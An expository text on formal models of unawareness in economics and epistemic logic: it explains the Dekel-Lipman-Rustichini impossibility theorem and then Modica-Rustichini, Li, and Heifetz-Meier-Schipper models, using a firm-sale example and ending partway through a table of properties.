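# Modelling unawareness of states and actions as missing dimensions

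## Why a fixed set of states leaves no room for unawareness

A person is unaware of something when she does not conceive of it at all, whereas an uncertain person has it in mind but does not know whether it is true. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS because the possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she had no answer, which is ordinary ignorance. Because people also say "aware" when they mean "knew", as in "I was aware of the red light", the formal literature specifies the narrower sense.

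The literature on unawareness began in the late 1980s in computer science and economics. According to *Awareness*, a handbook chapter (Schipper 2014), computer scientists wanted to represent people and machines with limited powers of reasoning, while economists wanted agents who reason faultlessly about everything they conceive of but fail to conceive of some things. Economists had a practical reason to care, because a contract cannot provide for a contingency that neither party has thought of. When the economist Oliver Hart was planning the construction of his house, for example, he did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. *Unawareness*, a shorter survey (Schipper 2014), places unawareness after risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can list the relevant contingencies and assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can still list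 them but has trouble with the probabilities. Under unawareness, her list of contingencies is defective.

Economists first tried to represent unawareness in their standard model of knowledge, which has a fixed set of states. Dekel and colleagues proved that if a few modest conditions hold, this model leaves no room for unawareness. Most later models are designed to avoid that result.

### States, events and knowledge

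Schipper uses one example to compare the models. Shares in a firm are now worth $100 each. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit, which would lower the value of each share by $20, but he does not know whether it will happen. A potential buyer has never thought of the lawsuit. She has thought of a possible innovation, a novel use for the firm's product, which would add $20 a share, but she does not know whether it will happen. The owner has never thought of the innovation. He knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and she knows that he is unaware of the innovation. Economists want to know whether the owner will sell if the buyer offers $100 a share.

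A state describes one way things could be and answers every question in the model. An outside analyst who has both questions in mind needs four states, because each question can be answered yes or no. The values below assume that the two effects are additive.

| State | Lawsuit? | Innovation? | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | yes | yes | $100 |
| s₂ | yes | no | $80 |
| s₃ | no | yes | $120 |
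| s₄ | no | no | $100 |

The set of all four states is the state space, S. An event is a set of states. The event L that there is a lawsuit is {s₁, s₂}, and the event N that there is an innovation is {s₁, s₃}. In terms of sets, the negation ¬E is the set of states outside E, "E and F" is the intersection E ∩ F, and E implies F when every state in E is also in F, written E ⊆ F.

Information enters through a possibility correspondence P, the rule that gives, for each state s, the set P(s) of states the agent considers possible there. She knows an event at s if it holds at every state she considers possible. The knowledge operator K collects the states where this is so:

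K(E) = {s ∈ S : P(s) ⊆ E}.

K(E) is a set of states, so it is also an event, and we can apply K to it. K(K(E)) is the event that she knows that she knows E, and K(¬K(E)) is the event that she knows that she does not know E. The latter is usually written K¬K(E) to save brackets.

In most economic applications the possibility sets form a partition. They divide S into blocks that do not overlap, and at each state the agent considers possible exactly the states in the same block, because she cannot tell them apart. An investor who has thought of both the innovation and the lawsuit, and has checked the court register to learn whether there is a lawsuit, has the blocks {s₁, s₂} and {s₃, s₄}. Neither block lies wholly inside N, so K(N) is empty, meaning that she never knows that there will be an innovation. Then ¬K(N) is the whole of S, and so is K¬K(N). The partition represents her uncertainty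 well, since at every state she knows that she does not know.

The owner is harder to model. He has no information about either matter, so the only partition that suits him has a single block, S itself. K(L) is empty and K¬K(L) = S, which is right, because he knows that he does not know about the lawsuit. But K(N) is also empty and K¬K(N) = S, which implies that he knows that he does not know about the innovation, even though he has never thought of it. The model does not distinguish his uncertainty about the lawsuit from his unawareness of the innovation. A related worry predates the literature on unawareness. Aumann's *Interactive epistemology I* takes up the question of why one may treat the space and the partitions as given and commonly known by the players.

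### Awareness defined through knowledge

Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed a definition in 1994 that puts a finger on the trouble. Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, restate it. A person can be certain of a matter, or consciously uncertain about it, which means not knowing and knowing that she does not know. Awareness covers both cases. In the notation of events,

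A(E) = K(E) ∪ K¬K(E),

where ∪ stands for "or". The agent is aware of E if she knows E or knows that she does not know E. Unawareness, U(E), is what remains: she does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.

Negative introspection is the principle that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it: ¬K(E) ⊆ K¬K(E). At any state, either K(E) or ¬K(E) holds, and if ¬K(E) holds, the principle implies K¬K(E). Either way, the agent meets the definition of awareness, so A(E) = S for every event E, and awareness is trivial because everyone is aware of everything.

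Partitions imply negative introspection. Suppose the agent does not know E at s, so her block P(s) is not contained in E. Every state in P(s) has the same block, so she does not know E at any of them. Since ¬K(E) holds throughout P(s), she knows at s that she does not know E.

Giving up partitions while keeping the single state space therefore seemed promising. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, in circulation since 1989) does this to model errors in processing information. In one example, a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays that scientists notice. If the layer is sound, there are no rays, but the scientists don't notice their absence and remain unsure whether the layer is decaying.

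Dekel and colleagues give a version with Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson and three states: a human intruder (a), a dog intruder (b) and no intruder (c). A human would make the dog bark, and a dog would make the cat howl. Watson draws the right conclusion from either noise and none from silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. He knows {a} only at a, and b is the only state at which he knows that he does not know {a}. At c, then, he does not know that there is a human intruder and does not know that he does not know it. By the 1994 definition he is unaware of the event at c, and he still counts as unaware if the chain of "does not know that he does not know" is extended to any length.

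At state c, Watson considers state a possible, which is an odd way to describe a man who has not thought of an intruder. He fails to see what the silence means. *Awareness and Partitional Informational Structures* (Rustichini and Modica, 1997) begins with a starker story of the same kind, in which, when the fact does not occur, the subject does not even think that it might.

The example has a second defect, on which Dekel and colleagues based their argument. At c, Watson is unaware of the human intruder but aware of being unaware of it. The event that he is unaware of {a} is {c}. He does not know {c} at any state, so "Watson does not know {c}" holds at every state. He knows whatever holds at every state, so he knows that he does not know {c}. He is therefore aware of {c} at every state.

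### What one expects of unawareness

Schipper's handbook chapter collects properties that researchers expect a good model of awareness to satisfy. He states them for sentences, where Ap means that the agent is aware of p and Kp means that she knows p.

| Property | Condition | In the firm example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge implies awareness | if Kp then Ap | To know that an innovation is coming, the buyer must have thought of it |
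| Symmetry | Ap exactly when A(not p) | Thinking of an innovation is also thinking of there being none |
| Conjunction | A(p and q) exactly when Ap and Aq | "A lawsuit and an innovation" is beyond the buyer, because the lawsuit is |
| Awareness of knowledge | Ap exactly when A(Kp) | If she can think of the innovation, she can think of knowing about it |
| Awareness reflection | Ap exactly when A(Ap) | She can think of her own awareness of the innovation |
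| Awareness introspection | if Ap then K(Ap) | She knows that she is aware of it |
| Weak negative introspection | if Ap and not Kp, then K(not Kp) | Not knowing whether the innovation will come, she knows that she does not know |

Several of these rest on a more general assumption that someone is aware of a compound sentence exactly when she is aware of every elementary sentence in it. Schipper concedes that this can fail, since people who can think of each of several things sometimes don't put them together. He accepts the assumption because it separates missing concepts from weak reasoning. He also defends the assumption that awareness has no degrees.

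Robert Stalnaker raised a philosophical objection to symmetry. On Modica and Rustichini's account, someone who is aware of a statement, its negation or its possibility is aware of all three. Stalnaker told them that he was aware that 1 = 1 but certainly not aware that 1 ≠ 1 was possible. They replied that the objection uses "possible" in two different senses.

Dekel and colleagues assume much less in their theorem than the table contains. They take U as given, instead of defining it through K, and require three conditions to hold for every event E.

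Plausibility requires that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If the agent is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. The 1994 definition is only a necessary condition here, because of the Watson example. Let E be {a, b}, "someone broke in". At c Watson does not know E and does not know that he does not know it, so by the 1994 definition he is unaware of it. But he does know that he does not know that he does not know it, which is a strange thing to know about something he has never conceived of.

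KU introspection is the condition that KU(E) = ∅, where ∅ is the empty event, so the agent never knows that she is unaware of E. The buyer may suspect that she has overlooked something, but she cannot know that she has overlooked the lawsuit, because knowing this would make her aware of it.

AU reflection, which Dekel and colleagues call "AU introspection", is the condition that U(E) ⊆ UU(E): if she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of E. Equivalently, if she can think about whether she is unaware of the lawsuit, she can think about the lawsuit.

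A fourth condition, necessitation, concerns only knowledge. It requires K(S) = S, so at every state the agent knows S, the event that always holds.

### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that if a model with one state space satisfies plausibility, KU introspection, AU reflection and necessitation, then U(E) = ∅ for every event E. The agent is unaware of nothing. The proof fits on a line:

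U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Suppose the agent is the buyer, the event E is the lawsuit L, and at some state she is unaware of L. By AU reflection, she is also unaware of U(L), her own unawareness of the lawsuit. The second half of plausibility, applied to the event U(L), then implies that she does not know that she does not know U(L). By KU introspection, she never knows U(L), so the event "she does not know U(L)" holds at all four states and is therefore S. This means that she does not know S. But by necessitation, she knows S at every state. This contradiction means there is no state at which she is unaware of the lawsuit.

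Any knowledge operator that comes from a possibility correspondence satisfies necessitation automatically, because P(s) is a subset of S whatever it contains. Dropping partitions while keeping possibility sets, as Geanakoplos does, therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Such models usually violate AU reflection, as the Watson example did. KU introspection is much easier to satisfy, because Tim van Zandt showed that it follows from plausibility and ordinary assumptions about knowledge.

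Giving up necessitation alone does not help much either. The first three steps of the proof do not use it, and they establish that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S), meaning that wherever the agent is unaware of E, she does not know S. Monotonicity is the principle that if E implies F, then knowing E implies knowing F. Every event implies S, so under monotonicity an agent who does not know S knows no event at all, and a buyer unaware of the lawsuit would know nothing.

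Modica and Rustichini had found a similar collapse in 1994 using symmetry. Symmetry restores full awareness when it is added to the 1994 definition and the usual logic of knowledge without negative introspection, in which what the agent knows is true, she knows what she knows, and she draws every consequence. The agent never knows U(E), and she knows that she does not, so she is aware of U(E) at every state. By symmetry she is also aware of its negation, A(E), at every state. To be aware of A(E), she must either know A(E) or know that she does not know it. She knows A(E) exactly where it is true, so knowing that she does not know it would mean knowing U(E), which never happens. She is therefore aware of A(E) only where A(E) holds, and since she is aware of it everywhere, A(E) holds everywhere.

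The 1998 theorem is the more telling of the two results because it requires neither symmetry nor a definition of awareness in terms of knowledge. It therefore still applies if one rejects the 1994 definition as too crude.

### Knowing the whole state space

Necessitation is the condition to suspect, although it looks the most harmless of the four. S is the event that holds in every state, so knowing it seems to require no information. Schipper notes that every standard notion of knowledge or belief in the literature satisfies necessitation, including the probabilistic ones.

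Necessitation requires the agent to know S, and how demanding that is depends on how S is put into words. "There will be an innovation or there will not" and "There will be a lawsuit or there will not" are both true at all four states, so the event for each is S. The buyer would agree with the statement about the innovation at once, but she cannot even consider the one about the lawsuit. A model with one space has only one S and one K(S), so it must give the same answer for both. The proof relies on this when it applies necessitation to the event "the buyer does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit", a truth that nobody can grasp without thinking of a lawsuit.

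According to Schipper, a person may fail to know a tautology because she has not worked it out, as mathematicians have not yet worked out the theorems they will prove next year, or because she lacks a concept that occurs in it. Only the lack of a concept is unawareness in the economists' sense. Dekel and colleagues do not say whether someone with no idea what p is would recognise "p implies p" as true. Their proof does not depend on the answer, because it derives the failure to know S instead of assuming it.

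Formally, K(S) can be smaller than S. Dekel and colleagues give a three-state example that satisfies all three conditions on unawareness, with an agent who at one state is unaware of some events and knows others. At that state, however, she is aware of S but does not know it. They reasonably find this unacceptable, because a person who is aware of a statement should at least know the obvious tautologies about it. For events, this requirement is weak necessitation, ¬U(E) ⊆ K(S), meaning that an agent who is aware of any event knows S. Adding it to the three conditions brings the collapse back in another form. An agent who is unaware of E does not know S, and an agent who does not know S is aware of nothing. The buyer, unaware of the lawsuit, would have to be unaware of the innovation too, so the model could not represent the example.

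Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, tries again to save the single space by revising necessitation so that the agent knows S only at states where she is unaware of nothing. Rathke wrongly infers that necessitation must fail wherever negative introspection does. Watson is a counterexample, since his possibility sets violate negative introspection while K(S) = S. Even apart from this error, the revised operator leads to the same trivial unawareness as before. The only event Watson knew at c was S, so under the revised operator he knows nothing there and is unaware of everything.

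### Two assumptions behind a single space

Dekel and colleagues looked for the source of the difficulty in the statements that events are supposed to represent. Each statement has a truth set, the set of states at which it is true. A model with a single state space that represents statements this way rests on two assumptions, which usually go unmentioned.

Event sufficiency is the assumption that a statement's truth set, the set of states where it is true, determines where the agent knows it and where she is aware of it. If two statements have the same truth set, she knows one wherever she knows the other, and the same holds for unawareness. The two tautologies about the firm have the same truth set, so under event sufficiency the buyer cannot know one and be unaware of the other.

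The other assumption is called "real states". It requires that at every state either a statement or its negation holds, never both, and that the obvious tautologies hold. This is trivially true of the analyst's states, but the same states also represent what the agent thinks might be the case. A state that the buyer has in mind does not settle whether there is a lawsuit, because the lawsuit does not appear in it. Dekel and colleagues consider "real states" at least as natural an assumption to drop as event sufficiency, and they give a small example of how one might drop it. The example has one real state, at which the agent believes she is in a different, subjective state. Some statements are neither true nor false in that subjective state, and these are the statements she is unaware of. Counterparts of all three conditions hold, and her unawareness is not trivial. They offer the example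 only to show the limits of their negative result and do not claim that it is a useful model.

Models of unawareness differ in which of these assumptions they give up. The awareness structures that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in 1988, ten years before the theorem, give up event sufficiency. They attach to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of, and the list can include one sentence but omit another that is true at exactly the same states. Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model gives up real states, since the states their subject conceives of contain only the facts he is aware of. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) also gives up real states, and uses several state spaces, some poorer than others, to handle more than one agent. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2015), Fritz and Lederman keep both assumptions and argue that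 the conditions on unawareness need not hold at states that are there only to describe what the agent has in mind.

### A missing question and a missing answer

In the models that give up real states, the agent's space usually lacks a whole question. In Modica and Rustichini's version, the full space contains every combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions about the elementary facts, and the subject's space contains every combination of answers to the questions he is aware of. The buyer's space is missing the lawsuit dimension, so it has only two states, innovation and no innovation. Her innovation state stands for both s₁ and s₃, and her other state for s₂ and s₄. Whatever happens, exactly one of her states describes it correctly, though incompletely.

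A person can also consider a question but be unaware of one of its possible answers. Suppose someone in Watson's place wonders whether a man has broken into the house but never considers that a dog might have. He has two possibilities in mind, a human intruder and no intruder. If a dog gets in, neither is correct, because his set of states is missing one, even though the states he has are detailed enough.

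Geanakoplos allows for something like this inside a single space by leaving some states out of every possibility set, and he describes them as states the agent cannot imagine. But if a state x belongs to no possibility set, then every P(s) lies within the rest of S, so under the knowledge operator the agent knows at every state that x has not occurred. The man who never thought of a dog, for example, would be certain that no dog had come in. By the 1994 definition, an agent who knows this about x is aware of x.

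## Missing questions: models of a single agent

The simplest way to model a missing question is to use two sets of states, a full one for the analyst and a less detailed one for the agent. Modica and Rustichini did this in 1999 with the generalized standard model.

### Objective and subjective states

An objective state in this model determines every elementary fact, as the analyst's four states do in the firm example. Each set of facts the agent might be aware of has its own space of subjective states, which determine only the facts in that set. A projection maps each objective state to one subjective state, which also determines what the agent is aware of at that objective state. If two objective states have the same projection, they must agree on every fact that the subjective state determines. The possibility correspondence assigns to each objective state a set of subjective states, all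 from one space.

The owner of the firm has thought only of the lawsuit, so the objective states s₁ and s₂ project to his subjective state "lawsuit", and s₃ and s₄ to "no lawsuit". He considers both subjective states possible whatever happens. The sentence "he does not know that there will be a lawsuit" is true at both, so he knows it. The sentence "he does not know that there will be an innovation" is true at all four objective states but at neither of his subjective states, because they contain nothing about innovations. He therefore does not know it, and by the 1994 definition he is unaware of the innovation. His possibility sets still partition his subjective states, and negative introspection fails only for facts that are missing from those states.

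Modica and Rustichini also gave a complete set of axioms for the model. In ordinary logics of knowledge, an agent who knows a sentence also knows every logically equivalent sentence. Their axioms restrict this rule to sentences about the same elementary facts, so the owner can know that there will or will not be a lawsuit without knowing that there will or will not be an innovation. In *Alternative Semantics for Unawareness*, Halpern later showed that the model is a special case of the awareness structures he had developed with Fagin.

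Schipper considers adding a second agent to a generalized standard model by simply adding another possibility correspondence. To reason about the buyer, the owner needs her possibility set at each of his own subjective states. In a generalized standard model, the possibility set at a subjective state always lies in that state's own space. At "lawsuit", then, the buyer must consider "lawsuit" possible, "no lawsuit" possible, or both. In every case she is aware of the lawsuit, so the owner must conclude that she is aware of it, although in the story he knows that she is not. He could think of her as unaware only if her possibility set lay in a space poorer than his own, one without the lawsuit. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) calls the extension to several agents nontrivial because it requires a lattice of state spaces with projections between them.

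### States built from questions

Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, starts from questions instead of sentences. Hearing a question one has not thought of is information, even without the answer. Li therefore separates awareness information, about what questions there are, from factual information, about their answers. She calls her model the product model because its states are all the combinations of answers. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published it in 2009.

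Let Q be the set of all relevant questions, each with the answer yes or no. For any subset R of Q, let S(R) be the set of all combinations of answers to the questions in R. The full state space is S(Q). Li adds to every state a symbol for "cogito ergo sum", so that an agent who has thought of no question still has one state in mind.

Two functions on the full states describe the agent. The awareness correspondence W gives the set W(t) of questions he has in mind at the full state t, and the possibility correspondence P gives the set P(t) of full states that his factual information leaves open. His subjective state space at t is S(W(t)). The states he considers possible are those in P(t), minus the answers to questions he has not thought of. Modica and Rustichini take the subjective spaces as given, whereas Li derives them from W and P.

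Li calls the information rational if t always belongs to P(t) and if neither W nor P varies across the states in P(t). The sets P(t) then form a partition, and the agent's awareness does not change within a block.

Her example is Charlie, who has occasional attacks in which he hears nothing and so cannot tell whether it is raining. He has never thought that he might have a hearing problem. The model has two questions, rain and hearing, and W contains only rain at every full state.

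| Full state | Rain? | Hearing problem? | Full states his information leaves open | Subjective states he considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | yes | yes | t₁, t₃ | rain, no rain |
| t₂ | yes | no | t₂ | rain |
| t₃ | no | yes | t₁, t₃ | rain, no rain |
| t₄ | no | no | t₄ | no rain |

During an attack Charlie notices only that he can't tell whether it is raining. Neither of his two states describes why he can't tell.

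Splitting every state into answers to questions does not restrict the model when there is only one agent. Li's companion paper *Modeling Unawareness in Arbitrary State Spaces* drops this product form and obtains an essentially equivalent model.

### What Charlie can and cannot think of

In the standard model, an event is just a set of states. In the product model, two events can hold at the same full states and still differ, because one of them takes more questions to state. Schipper therefore writes an event E as a pair: the set E* of full states where it holds, and the set q(E) of questions needed to state it. The agent is aware of E at t when he has all of those questions in mind. The unawareness operator collects the full states where he lacks at least one:

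U(E) = {t : q(E) is not contained in W(t)}.

| Event | Holds at | Questions needed | Can Charlie think of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | t₁, t₂ | rain | yes |
| It is raining or it is not | all four | rain | yes |
| He has a hearing problem | t₁, t₃ | hearing | no |
| He has a hearing problem or he does not | all four | hearing | no |
| It is raining and he has a hearing problem | t₁ | rain, hearing | no |
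| It is raining, and he may or may not have a hearing problem | t₁, t₂ | rain, hearing | no |

The first and last events in the table correspond to the same fact about the weather, but Charlie can think of only the first. The two questions generate 26 events, and he can think of six of them. That count includes a separate contradiction for each set of questions, since "it is raining and it is not" involves a different question from "he has a hearing problem and he does not".

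An event and its negation involve the same questions, so anyone who can think of an event can think of its negation. The conjunction of two events involves the questions of both. The symmetry and conjunction properties in Schipper's list therefore follow from Li's definition of events.

### How the model escapes the impossibility theorem

In the proof by Dekel and colleagues, the three conditions on unawareness imply that an agent who is unaware of E does not know the state space S, which contradicts necessitation. Li's model satisfies all three conditions when the information is rational, so there is still a state space that the agent does not know. But it is now the space built from the questions in E:

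U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S(q(E))).

For Charlie, this means that he does not know that he either has a hearing problem or does not, as one would expect of someone who has never thought about his hearing. Li replaces necessitation with subjective necessitation, which requires that the agent know S(W(t)), his own state space, at every full state t. Charlie therefore knows that it is either raining or not. This is consistent with his not knowing the tautology about hearing because the two tautologies are different events, even though both hold at all four full states.

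Li also limits monotonicity, which in a single space implied that an agent who did not know S knew nothing. In Li's model, if E implies F, an agent who knows E also knows F as long as F needs no questions beyond those in E. At t₂ Charlie knows that it is raining. This implies that it is raining or he has a hearing problem, but he does not know that, because it introduces the question of whether he has a hearing problem. The restriction seems reasonable, since he still draws every conclusion he can conceive of, and nobody expects a person to know a consequence he cannot formulate.

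### Subjective and objective knowledge

Li defines knowledge twice. Subjective knowledge belongs to the agent's own model. At t₂, for example, Charlie considers only the subjective state "rain" possible, and in that state he knows that it is raining. Objective knowledge is the analyst's record of the same thing, the set of full states at which the agent knows E in his own model:

K(E) = {t : q(E) ⊆ W(t) and P(t) ⊆ E*}.

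If E is "it is raining", K(E) is {t₂}. She needs both notions because K(E) is a set of full states, and Charlie cannot think about full states. To find whether he knows that he knows E, one must first work inside his subjective model, then record the full states where the answer is yes.

When the information is rational, the agent is either unaware of an event or knows whether he knows it. Modica and Rustichini's 1994 definition is therefore a theorem in her model. Without rationality, most of the properties still hold, but the agent may wrongly "know" that he is unaware of a particular event.

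In Li's 2008 text, objective knowledge includes awareness. Schipper's restatement uses the phrase to mean implicit knowledge, which requires only P(t) ⊆ E*, and adds awareness to get explicit knowledge. Li's objective knowledge therefore matches Schipper's explicit knowledge. For example, at t₁ Charlie's information leaves open t₁ and t₃, and he has a hearing problem at both. He therefore has objective knowledge of the problem in Schipper's sense, but not in Li's, because he has never thought of it.

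If someone now remarks that he could have a hearing problem, the remark adds a question to his space but doesn't rule out any full state. Under Li's rule for new information, he combines the new question with his old ones and still rules out whatever his earlier information ruled out. He then knows explicitly that he has a hearing problem, although he has received no new facts about it.

Li tells a version of the Watson story in which this is plausible. A horse has disappeared, and Watson knows that the dog did not bark, but he has not thought about whether there was an intruder. His subjective space has one state, with no answers in it. If someone asks him whether there could have been an intruder, he immediately says no, because the dog did not bark. This model describes him better than the three-state model did.

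Implicit knowledge may not become explicit so smoothly. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) includes an imaginary dinner conversation in which an economist asks a computer scientist why people who become aware of something should then know exactly what they had known implicitly before, given that their state of mind has changed. Whether they do is also hard to test, because asking people about something makes them aware of it. The economist has Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures in mind, but P plays the same role in Li's model. Watson is a favourable case because he remembers the silent dog, but a person may well have forgotten a detail that bore on no question he had in mind at the time.

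### Adding other agents

A second working paper, *Interactive Knowledge with Unawareness* (Li, 2008), gives every agent an awareness correspondence and a possibility correspondence. Each agent's subjective model is now a product model too, and it describes what everyone else knows and is aware of. It contains only questions that the agent has in mind, and the others' models within it can contain even fewer. In the firm example, the owner and the buyer have no question in common, so in the owner's model the buyer's space has a single state without answers. The owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, which the generalized standard model could not express.

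It is harder to say what an agent should believe about others when one of his own states covers cases in which they know different things. Suppose Charlie's friend Dorothy can always tell whether it is raining, but has never thought about Charlie's hearing. Her state "no rain" covers both t₃, where Charlie cannot tell whether it is raining, and t₄, where he can. Li's rule keeps the answers to the missing questions as they actually are. At t₂ Charlie's hearing is fine, so the rule uses t₄ for "no rain", and Dorothy believes that Charlie can always tell whether it is raining.

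The rule relies on the product structure, so that structure does restrict the model once there are several agents. Oddly, the rule also makes Dorothy's opinion of Charlie depend on a fact that she has no information about and has never considered. She has the same information at t₁ as at t₂, but at t₁ the rule makes her believe that Charlie cannot tell whether it is raining. The difficulty disappears under a stricter condition that Li introduces later, which Charlie's case violates. It requires that what an agent learns about the answer to one question does not depend on the answers to others.

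In Li's model, an agent assumes that others are aware of a question unless he can conceive of a situation in which they are not. This leads to false knowledge about other people. For example, Holmes, who has not considered that Watson might overlook the question of an intruder, "knows" that Watson knows there was none. Li proves, under conditions that keep everyone's information partitional, that such mistakes arise only when the other person is unaware of the event and the agent does not realise this.

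Unawareness can also create common knowledge, in which everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. At t₂ it is common knowledge between Charlie and Dorothy that it is raining. If Dorothy thought of Charlie's hearing problem, she would have to consider that he might not have heard the rain, and it would no longer be common knowledge that it is raining. Schipper wrote in 2014 that the relationship between Li's multi-agent model and the rest of the literature was still open, and no later result appears to have settled it. The equivalence that Belardinelli and Schipper prove is between awareness structures and the lattice models.

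## A lattice of state spaces for several agents

Heifetz and colleagues use a family of state spaces to represent what the firm's owner knows about the buyer's unawareness. At a state in one space, a person's possibility set can lie in a poorer space, and at the states in that set, another person's possibility set can lie in an even poorer space.

They also wanted a tool for studying unawareness without formal sentences. It was to be as simple as the one Aumann had given economists in 1976, which used only sets to study knowledge. They published the model in 2006.

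### Spaces, projections and events

The model starts with a collection of state spaces that have no states in common. The notation S ≽ T means that space S is at least as expressive as space T. Some pairs of spaces are unordered because each can express something the other cannot. The spaces form a complete lattice, so any collection of them has a least expressive space above them all and a most expressive space below them all. There is therefore a single most expressive space, whose states are full descriptions, and a single least expressive space.

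Whenever S ≽ T, a projection sends each state ω of S to a state ω↓T of T by erasing whatever T cannot express. Projections are surjective, meaning that every state of T is the projection of at least one state of S. They also commute, so projecting from a richer space to a poorer one gives the same result whether or not one passes through a space in between.

The firm example needs four spaces and nine states.

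| Space | States | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | $100, $80, $120, $100 |
| Lawsuit space | lawsuit, no lawsuit | $80, $100 |
| Innovation space | innovation, no innovation | $120, $100 |
| Bare space | status quo | $100 |

The state s₁, which has both a lawsuit and an innovation, projects to "lawsuit" in one space and to "innovation" in another. Both of these states project to "status quo".

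An event B↑ consists of a set B of states from a single space S, together with every state in a richer space that projects into B. B is the event's base, and S is its base space. The event L, that there is a lawsuit, has the base {lawsuit} and consists of the states "lawsuit", s₁ and s₂. The set {lawsuit} is not an event by itself, because whatever holds in a sparse description must also hold in every fuller version of it. Because of this requirement, only 22 of the 511 non-empty sets of the nine states are events.

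Negation stays within the spaces that can express the event:

¬(B↑) = (S ∖ B)↑,

where S ∖ B is the set of states in S outside B. The negation of L therefore consists of "no lawsuit", s₃ and s₄. The remaining three states, "innovation", "no innovation" and "status quo", belong neither to L nor to its negation. The assumption that Dekel and colleagues call "real states" fails at these three. A person whose possibility set consists of such states is unaware of the lawsuit.

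The conjunction of two events is their intersection. "A lawsuit and an innovation" contains only s₁, so its base space is the full space. To form their disjunction, one negates both events, intersects the negations and negates the result. "A lawsuit or an innovation" is {s₁, s₂, s₃}. The ordinary union would also include the states "lawsuit" and "innovation", although the whole disjunction cannot be expressed in either state's space.

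An event E implies F if E is a subset of F and F needs no richer space than E does. Contraposition therefore works only when the two events have the same base space. For example, "a lawsuit and an innovation" implies "a lawsuit", but "no lawsuit" does not imply "not both", because the state "no lawsuit" cannot express "not both".

Each space also has its own contradiction, the negation of the event that holds throughout it. Every contradiction is empty as a set, so Schipper tells them apart by defining an event as a pair, (B↑, S). The contradictions about lawsuits and innovations then differ in their second component. Counting its four contradictions, the firm example has 26 events, as many as Charlie's example had in Li's model.

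### Five conditions on what a person considers possible

Each person has a possibility correspondence P, which assigns a non-empty set of states to every state in every space. Heifetz and colleagues impose the conditions below, where ω is a state of the space S.

| Condition | Formal statement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | P(ω) lies within one space T, with S ≽ T | Having states from two spaces in mind at once, or conceiving of something that ω itself cannot express |
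| Generalized reflexivity | ω ∈ P(ω)↑ | Excluding the truth |
| Stationarity | If ω′ ∈ P(ω), then P(ω′) = P(ω) | Being unsure of one's own information or awareness |
| Projections preserve ignorance | If S ≽ T, then P(ω)↑ ⊆ P(ω↓T)↑ | Gaining knowledge or awareness when the description loses detail |
| Projections preserve knowledge | If P(ω) lies in R, and R ≽ T, then P(ω)↓T = P(ω↓T) | Losing knowledge or awareness that the poorer description can still express |

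Generalized reflexivity and stationarity play the role that partitions play in the standard model. For example, suppose the true state is s₁, which projects to "innovation" in the innovation space. If the buyer thinks in that space, she must consider "innovation" possible. The 2004 draft lists one more condition, "projections preserve awareness", which follows from the others.

The two conditions on projections determine what a poorer state, a simplified description of the world, includes about the people in it. This matters because another agent often has a poorer state in mind. In the firm example, the possibility sets are as follows.

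| At these states | The owner considers possible | The buyer considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | lawsuit, no lawsuit | innovation, no innovation |
| lawsuit, no lawsuit | lawsuit, no lawsuit | status quo |
| innovation, no innovation | status quo | innovation, no innovation |
| status quo | status quo | status quo |

The first row comes from the story, and the conditions determine the rest. For example, confinement requires the owner's possibility set at the state "innovation" to lie in either the innovation space or the bare space. If it lay in the innovation space, he would be aware of the innovation at "innovation" but unaware of it at s₁, the fuller version of the same state. Preservation of ignorance rules this out, so his possibility set lies in the bare space and he considers only "status quo" possible.

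The investor who has thought of both matters and has checked the court register illustrates what preservation of knowledge adds. At s₁ she considers s₁ and s₂ possible, so she knows that there is a lawsuit. Preservation of knowledge therefore requires her possibility set at the state "lawsuit" to be {lawsuit}. The other four conditions would also allow {lawsuit, no lawsuit}, but then the owner, who thinks in the lawsuit space, would be certain that she does not know there is a lawsuit.

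### Knowledge and awareness as events

The knowledge operator has its usual definition. For awareness, let S(E) be the base space of E, so that S(E)↑ contains every state that can express E:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

A(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ S(E)↑}

If no state qualifies, the result is the contradiction of the space S(E). Unawareness, U(E), is the negation of A(E). A person is aware of an event when she thinks in a space that can express it. Heifetz and colleagues proved that K(E) and A(E) are events with the same base space as E, so one can apply the operators repeatedly and combine those of different people.

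Let N be the event that there is an innovation. The owner's possibility set is always in the lawsuit space or the bare space, so it never lies within N, and his K(N) is the contradiction of the innovation space. The negation of K(N), the event that he does not know N, therefore holds at six states: "innovation", "no innovation" and the four full states. His possibility set never lies within these six states either, so he does not know that he does not know N, and U(N) holds at all six. At a full state, the buyer's possibility set does lie within the six, so she knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation.

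Heifetz and colleagues derive the following main properties, where Ω is the set of all states in all spaces and subscripts distinguish two people.

| Property | Statement |
|---|---|
| Truth | K(E) ⊆ E |
| Positive introspection | K(E) ⊆ KK(E) |
| Monotonicity | If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F) |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω |
| Awareness as knowledge of a tautology | A(E) = K(S(E)↑) |
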